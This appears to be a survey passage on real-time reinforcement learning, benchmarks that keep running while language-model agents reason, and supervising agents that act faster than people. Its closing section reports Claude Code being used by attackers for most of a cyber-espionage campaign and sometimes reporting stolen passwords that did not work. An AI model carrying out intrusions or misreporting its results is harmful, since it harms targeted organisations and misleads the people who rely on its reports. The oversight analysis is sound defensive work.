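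Travnik and colleagues tested this on one joint of a robot arm, which rotated quickly until the agent stopped it. At a random moment the agent's observation changed from "Normal" to "Emergency", after which it lost reward in proportion to the time it took to stop the joint. They added delays of up to 500 milliseconds to the update, to represent an agent learning many predictions about its sensors at once. At 3.33 microseconds per prediction, 500 milliseconds is enough for about 150,000 predictions. Over 30 trials of 20 episodes, Reactive SARSA reacted significantly faster at every delay. Its median reaction time was about half the added delay, in line with the calculation above.

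In a second experiment, the arm moved towards an egg, and a person pressed a button to stop it as close to the egg as possible without touching it. Across the four participants, each algorithm controlled 80 episodes, with an added learning delay of 50 milliseconds. Standard SARSA had more than four times as many failed stops as Reactive SARSA, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop. The algorithm changed at random between episodes and the participants didn't know which one was running, so they couldn't compensate by pressing the button earlier.

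Both agents had learned the task before the egg test, so switching off learning would also have removed the delay. Travnik and colleagues imagine an extreme case, an agent that predicts its environment perfectly. If finishing sooner earns more reward, that agent should stop learning and even stop observing, because both take time and it gains no new information from either.

### Separate processes for acting and learning

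On a processor with several cores, an agent can keep acting while it learns. *A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control* (Hester, Quinlan and Stone, 2011) splits an agent into three parallel threads. The acting thread adds each new experience to a list, records the current state and returns the best action according to the latest plan. A second thread uses the list to improve a copy of the environment model, and the other threads use the old model until the copy is ready to replace it. The third thread plans by tree search from the current state.

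To measure the effect of this, they tested agents on Mountain Car in a simulator that waited for each agent. At 25 and 100 actions a second, the parallel agent earned significantly less reward over the first five episodes than agents that completed every update before acting. At 10 actions a second, it did not do significantly worse than a sequential agent with the same planner. It needed at most five extra episodes to learn the task. It finished its first episode within 20 seconds, while the sequential agent with the same planner took 142 seconds and one that planned exactly took 1,541.

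Hester and colleagues then had the agent learn to control the pedals of a real car, choosing 20 actions a second. After 18 episodes, or three minutes of driving, it could accelerate from 2 metres per second to a target speed of 5 metres per second and hold it. Sequential agents did worse in a simulation of a similar task. The simulated car kept its pedals in place until the next command arrived, and the wait varied, so the same action had different effects. With random target speeds, the parallel agent began to outperform the car's existing controller after about an hour of simulated driving. However, engineers had tuned that controller for the real car, so it may have been at a disadvantage in the simulator.

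Updates take much more computation when an agent learns from camera images. In *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, Yuan and Mahmood (2022) used SAC to train a robot arm to bring its fingertip to a target on a monitor. The sequential agent needed a cycle long enough to fit in an update, while the asynchronous agent always acted every 40 milliseconds. They trained each agent for two hours and averaged five runs per configuration.

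| Cost of learning | Sequential cycle time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small images, batches of 128 | 80 ms | About equal |
| Images with four times as many pixels | 120 ms | Asynchronous better |
| Small images, batches of 512 | 200 ms | Asynchronous better |

The tie in the first row surprised Yuan and Mahmood, since the asynchronous agent acted twice as often. They suggest that the shorter cycle also made learning harder, because exploration became less consistent and rewards had to pass back through more steps. Between the first and last rows, the sequential agent's performance fell further when the target moved than when it stayed still. Using one process to draw samples from memory and another to update the network also helped with large batches. An update cycle then took only as long as the slower task, rather than as long as both tasks combined.

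SAC used the same settings at every cycle time. This may have disadvantaged the sequential agent, because long cycles required a lower discount factor on Farrahi and Mahmood's robot arm.

*Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a different arm, with 25 two-hour runs in each of four settings. Asynchronous learning was significantly better even with small images, where the cycle times were 40 and 75 milliseconds. With large images, the asynchronous agent made fewer network updates than either sequential agent but outperformed both. Parsaee and colleagues conclude that faster responses and more data mattered more than the number of updates. This arm often halted when the cycle time was around 100 milliseconds, so it may also be less tolerant of slow control than the one Yuan and Mahmood used.

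### When the learner and the actor drift apart

When acting and learning run separately, either can get ahead of the other. In Yuan and Mahmood's first setting, the learner could make updates much faster than the robot supplied data. Updating that fast risked settling too early on a poor policy, so Yuan and Mahmood allowed only one update per action. The opposite problem arises when the robot is still using an old copy of the policy, because its data then come from choices the current policy might no longer make.

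SAC can learn from data collected by a different policy, but PPO assumes that the policy it is improving also collected the data. *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of mismatch between these policies. Backward lag is already present when an update begins, because an older policy collected the data. Forward lag builds up during the update, as the learner takes several steps using the same batch.

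They measure both with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. PPO's theory guarantees that an update improves the policy by at least the gain estimated from the data minus a penalty that grows with this distance. With backward lag, part of the penalty is there from the start, so the guaranteed improvement is negative even for an update that changes nothing.

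Honari and colleagues remove backward lag by re-estimating, once per batch, how good each recorded action is for the learner's own policy. When forward lag passes a threshold, they drop the data points that would increase it. In their simulated MuJoCo tasks, the actors used policies picked at random from a store of earlier ones. Every algorithm they tested got worse as the store grew, but theirs held up better than PPO.

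In language-model training, where the environment usually waits, a large lag can ruin a run. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares two runs that differed only in the lag setting. The run with a lag of 1 stayed at a score of about 0.30, while the run with a lag of 8 reached 0.34 and then collapsed to 0.14. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that a larger lag also slows early learning, and that data become outdated both while the model generates them and while they wait for the learner. Engineers can measure the lag before it does damage by recording the policy version behind each action.

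### Fine-tuning large robot policies

With vision-language-action models, both learning and inference are slow, and the robot never executes many of the actions in each chunk. If a chunk has 32 actions and inference takes six frames, the robot executes only the actions for frames 6 to 11, because the first six are ready too late and the next chunk replaces the last 20.

A learning algorithm that doesn't account for this treats all 32 actions as the cause of the reward. For example, the new chunk may open the gripper in frame 3, while the old chunk, which is still in control, keeps it closed. If the robot succeeds, the algorithm credits opening the gripper, which never happened. Methods that improve the policy by following the gradient of the Q-function are also affected, because they adjust every action in the chunk towards a higher estimated value, including the 26 that the robot didn't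 carry out.

*SmoothRL* (2026), by the robotics company Astribot, restricts the gradient to the six actions that the robot does carry out. With ã for the actions carried out during inference, the policy π maximises

E[ Q(s, ã₀…ã₅, π(s)₆…π(s)₁₁) ].

The critic still needs ã as an input, which is a form of state augmentation. The system holds back any chunk that is ready early, padding every delay to the maximum, so that the boundaries stay at the same frames. The robot also uses this timing during training, so the data match the conditions it will face later.

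In the experiments, a small network learned to correct the actions of a frozen π0.5 model, and a person could intervene during training. After 250 episodes, the robot tossed an object into a bin in 17 of 18 trials, up from 7. It capped a pen in 10 of 12, up from 1, and cut open a box in 9 of 10, up from 3. Performance on the box task dropped at first, with only 2 successes after 150 episodes. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the restricted gradient contributes, because the experiments did not compare it with a gradient through the full chunk. Each task also had only one training run, and the tests used the same starting positions as the training.

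In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) also keep the large model frozen, but train a small policy to choose the random numbers that the model refines into actions. If this policy receives only the observation from the start of inference, its problem is no longer Markov, and standard algorithms may fail to learn. Zhu and colleagues therefore also give the policy the committed actions.

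They also give the small policy a newer observation. The model first processes the camera images and the instruction, and needs the random numbers only when it starts to generate actions, so the small policy can run at that point and use a more recent image.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot that plugged in a connector, put a shoe in a bag and positioned a bag. Its success rate rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 episodes. The same method with real-time chunking but without the added inputs struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in that time, and took nearly twice as long on the third. A version with only the committed actions added did about as well as the full method, except in positioning the bag. The second image was only three frames (50 milliseconds) newer than the first, which may explain why it often added little. In one simulated task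 with a delay of four frames, the second observation helped much only if it was at most two frames old.

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* by correcting the actions after the large model has finished. The model proposes several chunks, a small policy edits each one using the latest observation, and the critic picks the best. They tested this on four tasks with moving objects, such as balancing a ball and taking an object from another robot arm. With at most 10 minutes of robot data per task, average success rose from 42% to 97%. The method they built on, combined with real-time chunking but without the late edits, reached 83%. Speed alone was not enough, since a small policy that responded without delay but had no large model behind it reached only 15%.

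Late corrections don't always work this well. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, adding a small correction based on the current state to every action worked less well than their own method. Dong and colleagues also let the critic choose among several candidates, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested the other's full method.

*DelayOPSD* (2026) trains a delayed policy without a reward signal, by teaching it to imitate the actions it would have chosen with an up-to-date observation. The training uses situations from the policy's own attempts, especially failed ones, because the delayed and up-to-date actions differ more there than in expert demonstrations, where they are nearly the same. On a real robot, this raised the success rate from 46% to 62%. However, the method teaches the policy only to make up for the delay, whereas reinforcement learning can also correct mistakes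 the policy would make even without a delay.

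## Testing language-model agents without pausing the environment

Robot policies can train with the delays they will face, but most tests of language-model agents remove delay by pausing the environment while the model reasons. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes most earlier agent benchmarks as static or synchronous in this sense. Even a simulation with a calendar can wait for the agent. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated business, but time advances only when the agent acts, according to *ARE* (2025), a paper on the software behind *Gaia2*. New events such as sales arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

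### What a paused score can and cannot show

Pausing the environment tests whether an agent can choose a good action, separately from whether it can choose one in time. If an agent fails with unlimited time, a faster processor won't help it. A paused test is also easier to repeat, because the score doesn't depend on the processor, the network or how busy the provider's servers are. It is the right test for tasks where nothing changes while the agent decides.

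A paused test can rank agents in the wrong order for an environment that keeps moving. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on the same tasks in six games. GPT-6.1-sol reasons for about 19 seconds before each action. Jev, a "decision model" that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text, takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

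Two models can also score the same when the environment is paused but differently when it keeps running. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks built from simulated websites and games, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks with the environment paused, but 14% and 24% respectively with it running. More reasoning effort helped all six models tested when the environment was paused, but had mixed effects when it kept running.

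The paused score is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what the agent could achieve if it were fast enough. The limit isn't strict, since Jev did better in one of Pan and colleagues' games when the game didn't pause. A tester who runs both versions can tell whether an agent needs to make better decisions or faster ones.

### Building a test in which the clock runs

The environment first needs its own thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the agent's. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a multiplayer shooting game. Each agent has two buffers. The game writes its newest observation to one, and the agent reads it when ready and writes an action to the other. In every frame, the game carries out any action it finds and empties the action buffer, so that it never uses one decision twice. If the buffer is already empty, the game uses the default action.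 A slow agent therefore doesn't delay the game or the other players. The tester also has to check that the game keeps pace. On one workstation, ROAR could supply camera images every 40 milliseconds to 12 players, but not to 16.

Evaluators have to fix and publish the default action, because it can account for much of the score. While the model is working out its answer, the character in ROAR stands still, whereas in Pan and colleagues' games the last control stays active. GPT-5.4 typically takes 1.5 seconds to answer in ROAR, where each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so it controls its character in about one frame out of 37 and the character stands still in the rest.

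The test's designer must also choose how to measure time. Wall-clock time includes every delay a user would experience, but also delays from server failures, which are little evidence of how well the agent performs. Froger and colleagues avoid this problem by pausing the simulation during each response and then moving its clock forward by the time the model took to generate the answer. A test can therefore pause the program, as long as it still counts the time the agent took. Pausing is impossible if a person or a physical machine takes part.

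The alternative is a token clock. If it runs at κ tokens per simulated second and the model generates n tokens before it acts, the action takes effect after

Δt = n / κ

seconds. Tang and colleagues set κ to 64, so a model that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds late. On this clock, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%. Both did better than on the wall clock but far worse than in the paused version, so slow servers explain only part of their failures.

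The token clock advances by the same amount per token for a small, fast model as for a large, slow one, and it ignores the time spent reading long inputs. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Tang and colleagues had to leave decision models out of this comparison because those models don't report token counts. A token clock is suitable for comparing agent designs built on one model, but deciding which model to deploy requires the wall clock.

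Tests should vary difficulty and time pressure separately, since either could cause an agent to fail a hard task under a tight deadline. Wang and colleagues isolated time pressure by running a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B, in a game with 250-millisecond frames and changing only the artificial delay added to the model.

| Added delay | Average score | Frames with an action from the model |
|---|---|---|
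| None | 0.33 | 74% |
| 250 ms | 0.29 | 49% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.18 | 20% |
| 3,000 ms | 0.12 | 8% |

The last column, which Wang and colleagues call effective action frequency, is the simplest way to report missed deadlines. Readers also need the score, because a model can act in every frame and still choose poor actions. Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, supplied an action in 99% of these frames but scored 0.07, compared with 0.06 for random actions.

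The report should also include the age of each action, meaning how much time has passed since the model saw the environment. Pan and colleagues distinguish the time until the model responds from the time until its action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. But the response took 824 milliseconds and a frame lasted 667, so the snake moved down first and the late turn killed it. Averages can hide such cases, and so can single attempts. In Tang and colleagues' tests, where the environment kept running, the best success rate was 44%, but no model completed more than 36% of the tasks on all three attempts.

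### Three games and a token clock

*Realtime Reasoning Gym*, whose timeout loop appeared at the start, varies difficulty and time pressure independently. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare agent designs. In Freeway, the player must cross eight lanes of traffic in as few steps as possible, and a collision sends it back to the start. In Snake, the player eats apples that disappear after a while and must avoid walls and its own growing body. In Overcooked, the player and a scripted partner prepare onion soup.

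Each game has one difficulty setting: the minimum number of steps needed to cross the road, the number of obstacles, or the length of a kitchen counter the cooks must walk around. Time pressure increases as the token limit per frame falls from 32,000 to 4,000. Wen and colleagues ran every agent 32 times in each setting, four times from each of eight starting situations. They scaled the scores so that the lowest reward in any run became 0 and the highest became 1, which means a score of 1 is not necessarily perfect play.

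The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one action per frame based on the newest observation. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length. Its reasoning may take several frames, during which the default action applies, and the agent then carries out a list of moves. AgileThinker combines the two models. The table gives averages over the three games.

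| Difficulty | Tokens per frame | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Time pressure doesn't affect the reactive agent because its answers fit within even the shortest frame. It fails on harder games because it can't look far enough ahead. In Snake, it goes for the nearest apple and gets trapped. The planning agent can detect such traps, but its plan starts from where the snake was several frames ago, so following that plan can steer the snake into a wall.

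Two simpler remedies did less well. Cutting off R1's reasoning after 4,000 tokens gave an average score of 0.01, mostly because R1 hadn't yet produced a valid action. The other remedy had R1 write a short program that chooses every move and runs almost instantly. In medium Freeway with 16,000 tokens per frame, this scored 0.96, slightly more than AgileThinker's 0.93, because an ordinary search algorithm solves the game. No such algorithm exists for Snake or Overcooked, where the programs scored 0.23 and 0.46.

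### AgileThinker's two threads

AgileThinker runs R1 in one thread and V3 in another. Suppose a frame lasts 8,000 tokens and V3 may use 2,000 of them. R1 reasons throughout the frame from the observation it started with. After 6,000 tokens, V3 receives the newest observation and everything R1 has written so far, and must choose an action before the frame ends. R1 then continues its unfinished reasoning in the next frame.

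V3's instructions describe R1's reasoning as a reference that may be out of date, and V3 decides how much of it still applies. In one game of Snake, R1 was still working on the board from step 1 when the game reached step 3, but it had already found that eating the nearest apple would end in a collision. V3 read this unfinished reasoning and turned towards a safer apple, whereas an agent that waited for R1's finished plan would have received the warning too late.

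Running two models at once takes more computation, which could explain the advantage by itself. Wen and colleagues therefore made the two threads take turns, so that together they produced no more tokens than a single model would. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. All three scores were still well above those of either model alone.

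The number of tokens reserved for V3 in each frame needs tuning. The best value was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games, close to the most V3 used when it ran without a limit. With only 500 tokens, V3 couldn't finish reading R1's advice and acting on it.

AgileThinker is the best design only at intermediate token budgets. With 32,000 tokens per frame, the planning agent alone did slightly better on average. In Snake with 4,000, the reactive agent did better, at 0.48 against 0.42. The intermediate range was narrower with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which Wen and colleagues tested on hard games with reasoning switched off for the reactive agent and on for the planning agent. With 8,000 tokens per frame, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 and the reactive agent 0.42. With 4,000, AgileThinker fell to 0.39, just below the reactive agent. As fast models improve, the planning agent has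 to contribute more to justify the time it takes from the reactive agent.

AgileThinker also needs access to the reasoning as the model writes it, which several commercial providers don't offer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass on only finished plans. This version scored 0.26 in medium Freeway with 4,000 tokens per frame, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent.

The token clock closely tracked the running time of whole games on DeepSeek's own service. That time in seconds was close to 0.0473 times the number of tokens plus 335, and this line explained 99.9% of the variation. However, totals over a whole game average out the occasional slow response that makes an agent miss a deadline, so the fit doesn't show that the token clock captures those delays. AgileThinker also beat the reactive agent when the games ran on a real clock, scoring 0.88 to 0.24 in Freeway, 0.45 to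 0.37 in Snake and 0.89 to 0.57 in Overcooked.

In that test, one frame lasted six minutes, so a 100-step game of Snake takes ten hours. These results are evidence about agents that have minutes to respond. Tang and colleagues allow 64 tokens per observation, roughly one-sixtieth of what even the shortest frames here allow.

A slow model can also think before the game starts. In Pan and colleagues' method, GPT-6.1-sol studies the games that Jev lost, tries other moves in paused copies of them, and writes instructions for Jev's next games. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise the score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on unseen tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. This method avoids running two models at once, but the instructions can't be adapted during play to a situation that nobody foresaw.

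### A shooting game with frames of 40 milliseconds

ROAR tests much faster reactions. Players move through an arena with obstacles in first person for up to five minutes. In the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. In the competitive level, the four fight until one is left. Other levels have two teams of two, or a single player. Wang and colleagues tested five models with long reasoning switched off, both in a paused version and with frames of 250 and 40 milliseconds. Scores run from 0 to 1.

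| Model | Typical response time | Cooperative: paused / 250 ms / 40 ms | Competitive: paused / 250 ms / 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.68 / 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.11 |

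When the environment didn't pause, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost most of its ability to cooperate but still won most of its fights, because its opponents were struggling too. The weaker models even gained slightly in the competitive level, because the stronger ones played worse. A score against other slow agents therefore doesn't show how an agent would do against a fast one, and a test of a single agent should use a fixed opponent. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple bot with fixed rules and almost no delay. It scored 0.34 in the cooperative level at both speeds, more than any language model they tested there.

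Changes that improve an agent's score in a paused game can stop helping when the game runs in real time. Wang and colleagues gave one copy of Gemini control of all four players and, separately, added a framework that gave the model a memory and several rounds of reasoning. Both changes improved its cooperative score in the paused game. But they also increased its response time from 3.2 seconds to 4.9 and 5.9 seconds, and neither clearly helped when the game ran at 40 milliseconds per frame. Qwen 3.5 9B, which still responded in about a fifth of a second with the framework, kept some of the gain.

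Training in a paused game carried over to a running one, at least for a fast model. After 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning in the paused single-player level, Gemma-4 E4B's score in that level rose from 0.06 to 0.17. In the running game, its score rose from zero to 0.14 with 250-millisecond frames and to 0.08 with 40-millisecond frames. Gemma usually answers within a quarter of the longer frame, so for this model the running game was not very different from the paused one. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that takes three seconds to answer would benefit as much.

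### Phone apps, trading and fighting

*Gaia2* tests agents on office-like work using a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Simulated time passes while the model reasons. GPT-5's results at three levels of reasoning effort move in opposite directions.

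| Reasoning effort | Tasks with many actions in order | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the models spent generating, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the tasks with deadlines instead of none, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 8.1% to 26.7%. So GPT-5 had failed about a third of these tasks only because it was too slow. It still failed the rest. Some of those call for several actions at nearly the same moment, which the test's single-threaded software couldn't fully express.

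In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance between speed and quality in two competitive tasks. They used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and made them faster by storing some of their parameters less precisely. In a trading simulation, the best model had 14 billion parameters and answered in 713 milliseconds. Models with 7 billion were faster but lost money. In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the best model had 3 billion parameters and answered in 195 milliseconds. One with 1.5 billion answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse, partly because each move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds, so the extra speed didn't help.

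Compressing a model to make it faster can also suddenly make it perform worse. As Kang and colleagues compressed the 3-billion-parameter model further, its win rate against the uncompressed version rose from 72.5% at 222 milliseconds to 80% at 200. It then fell to 12.5% at 178, because the model had become too inaccurate.

The trading result is weak evidence about real markets. The simulation used two companies' shares on one day, and the researchers themselves chose the rule that made prices worse with delay. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, real high-frequency traders have to decide in microseconds, so a model that takes 713 milliseconds would be hundreds of thousands of times too slow. The result does show that the best model depends on the task, even when both tasks reward speed.

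### Interrupting a model while it reasons

All of these tests let the environment change without telling the model until it has finished. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) instead interrupted models working on mathematics and programming problems. They first recorded a model's full reasoning, then cut it off after 10% to 90% of its length and either demanded an answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem.

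When forced to answer, the models behaved much like anytime algorithms, giving better answers the later they were interrupted. But on hard problems, an early interruption could make the final answer up to ten times as long, because the model kept reasoning inside it, for example in the comments of a program. A test that counts only the tokens in the section marked as reasoning would not measure this delay.

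R1 coped much worse with a cut-off in Wen and colleagues' games, where it usually produced no action. Wu and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning at a fraction of its own length and could ask for an answer in a set format. Wen and colleagues used a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, which may come very early in a long chain of reasoning. In Overcooked, R1 scored 0 with that limit and 0.66 with 8,000 tokens, so designers should find out how much reasoning a model needs before relying on its partial answers.

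Asking the models to hurry worked on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Corrections caused the most trouble, and they most resemble what happens in a changing environment. In one programming problem, for example, scores started at 0, and a message during the reasoning changed this to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when such updates came late. Models often expressed doubt about the update and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that the model had checked the update and that the update came from the user, solved this on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on competition problems and programming. All the updates were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether this sentence would also make a model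 accept a false update.

These results may help explain why AgileThinker works. It never interrupts R1 with new information, and V3 reconciles R1's earlier reasoning with the current state of the environment. But the evidence is indirect, because Wu and colleagues tested mainly models with public weights, on single problems with one interruption each. Most commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

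### How far games stand in for office and web work

Across these tests, longer reasoning can help an agent when the environment waits and hurt it when the environment doesn't, whether the agent is dodging turrets or ordering a cab. Speed isn't enough either, since the fastest models in ROAR and *Street Fighter* did badly. These findings have held across several generations of models. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are old by now, but GPT-6 Astra, the best model in Tang and colleagues' tests, still failed more than half of the tasks.

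Actual scores carry over much less well. Tang and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of task and also tested 27 people recruited online.

| | Web tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 52.2% | 31.7% |
| People | 7.3% | 72.0% |

People did far better than agents in the games, but the agents did better on the web tasks because they could read long instructions quickly, while the participants needed time to understand unfamiliar rules. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, which matters more for dodging an obstacle than for filling in a form. The participants' 7.3% on the web tasks probably understates what people can do at work, where they know the website and have done the task before.

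Games also differ from office work in how often something relevant happens. A snake in a game has to turn every few frames and soon dies if the agent takes the default action, while an inbox may stay the same for an hour, and doing nothing is usually harmless until a deadline passes. For much of that hour the environment effectively waits, so a paused test is accurate. The hard part is noticing the one message that makes the current plan wrong, and *Gaia2* and the experiments with corrections test this more directly than ROAR does.

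A company that wants to test an agent for its office could replay a week of recorded messages at their original times, with the clock running while the agent works. The replay would show which deadlines the agent misses and how old its information is when it acts. It would be less reliable when the agent's actions would have changed what colleagues wrote, and testing those cases requires simulated or real colleagues.

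## Supervising agents that act faster than people can respond

When a company deploys an agent, someone has to supervise it, and that person is often slower than the agent. For the supervisor, the agent is part of an environment that doesn't wait. The agent keeps acting while the supervisor reads a log entry and decides how to respond, so the supervisor is judging an old state and any correction arrives late.

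### How many actions escape a stop

Suppose an agent takes r actions a second, and T seconds pass between its first bad action and the moment a stop takes effect. In that time the agent completes

N = r × T

actions. At 10 actions a second and a response time of 30 seconds, N is 300. If each action takes one frame, the supervisor has a delay of 300 frames.

The response time is much longer than the second a person needs to press a button, because the problem has to appear on a screen, the supervisor has to notice and understand it, and the command has to reach the agent. A supervisor who looks at the screen only once every ten minutes adds five minutes on average, which raises N from 300 to 3,300.

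N doesn't measure harm, because some actions do more harm than others. Three hundred wrongly filed e-mails are easier to fix than one deleted database. If each action can cause a loss of at most s, the total loss before the stop is at most r × T × s. A designer can therefore limit the loss by slowing the agent (r), shortening the response time (T) or reducing the loss that any one action can cause (s).

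### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented failures of this kind come from financial markets. The trading systems involved followed fixed rules and were not reinforcement learners, so these cases are not evidence about how a learning agent comes to misbehave. They are still relevant to learning agents because what happens between the first bad action and when the system is stopped depends on the system's speed and on what people can see and do.

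Knight Capital was a US broker whose order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the router's failure to a software update. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. On that server, a setting meant for the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and didn't retest the function. When it was switched on again, it kept sending orders indefinitely.

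Starting at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router kept trading.

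Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display account limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. If the position grew evenly, it passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have responded in that time, but an automatic check could have.

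Knight's engineers then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. As the router kept trading, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

Suppose ten minutes offline would have cost the broker $1 million in business. Ten more minutes of investigation while connected cost about $100 million at that morning's average rate of loss. Disconnecting first was therefore the better choice even if staff thought there was only a 2% chance of a serious fault, though it may have looked drastic for a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Staff couldn't have known the average rate of loss at the time, which is a good reason to work out such a rule in advance.

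Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to block erroneous or excessive orders before they reach the market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

One system caused the damage at Knight, but many were involved on 6 May 2010, when they reacted to one another and US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published their main findings that September, and these are included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

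"Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010" describes a fund that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 that afternoon. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. By then the panic had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

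People still disagree about what caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger it but made it worse by how they reacted. US authorities later accused a trader in London of contributing with orders he never meant to fill, but several commentators doubted that these could have had so large an effect. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who needed 30 seconds to respond would have missed both the 14 seconds of frantic trading and the pause that followed.

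### AI agents at machine speed

An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, so its supervisor can't assume, as Knight's could, that it will keep making the same mistake. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of such an agent in a cyberattack. It describes how a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and at its peak made several requests a second.

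The attackers also had to supervise the agent, which they did by requiring human approval at a few important points. Anthropic estimates there were four to six of these per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Review therefore took at most about a seventh of the total time. It was useful because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, and the delay mattered little because a company's network doesn't usually change much in ten minutes.

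The defenders were much slower. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, although it banned accounts as it found them. An agent making three requests a second could make 10,800 in the first hour of such an investigation.

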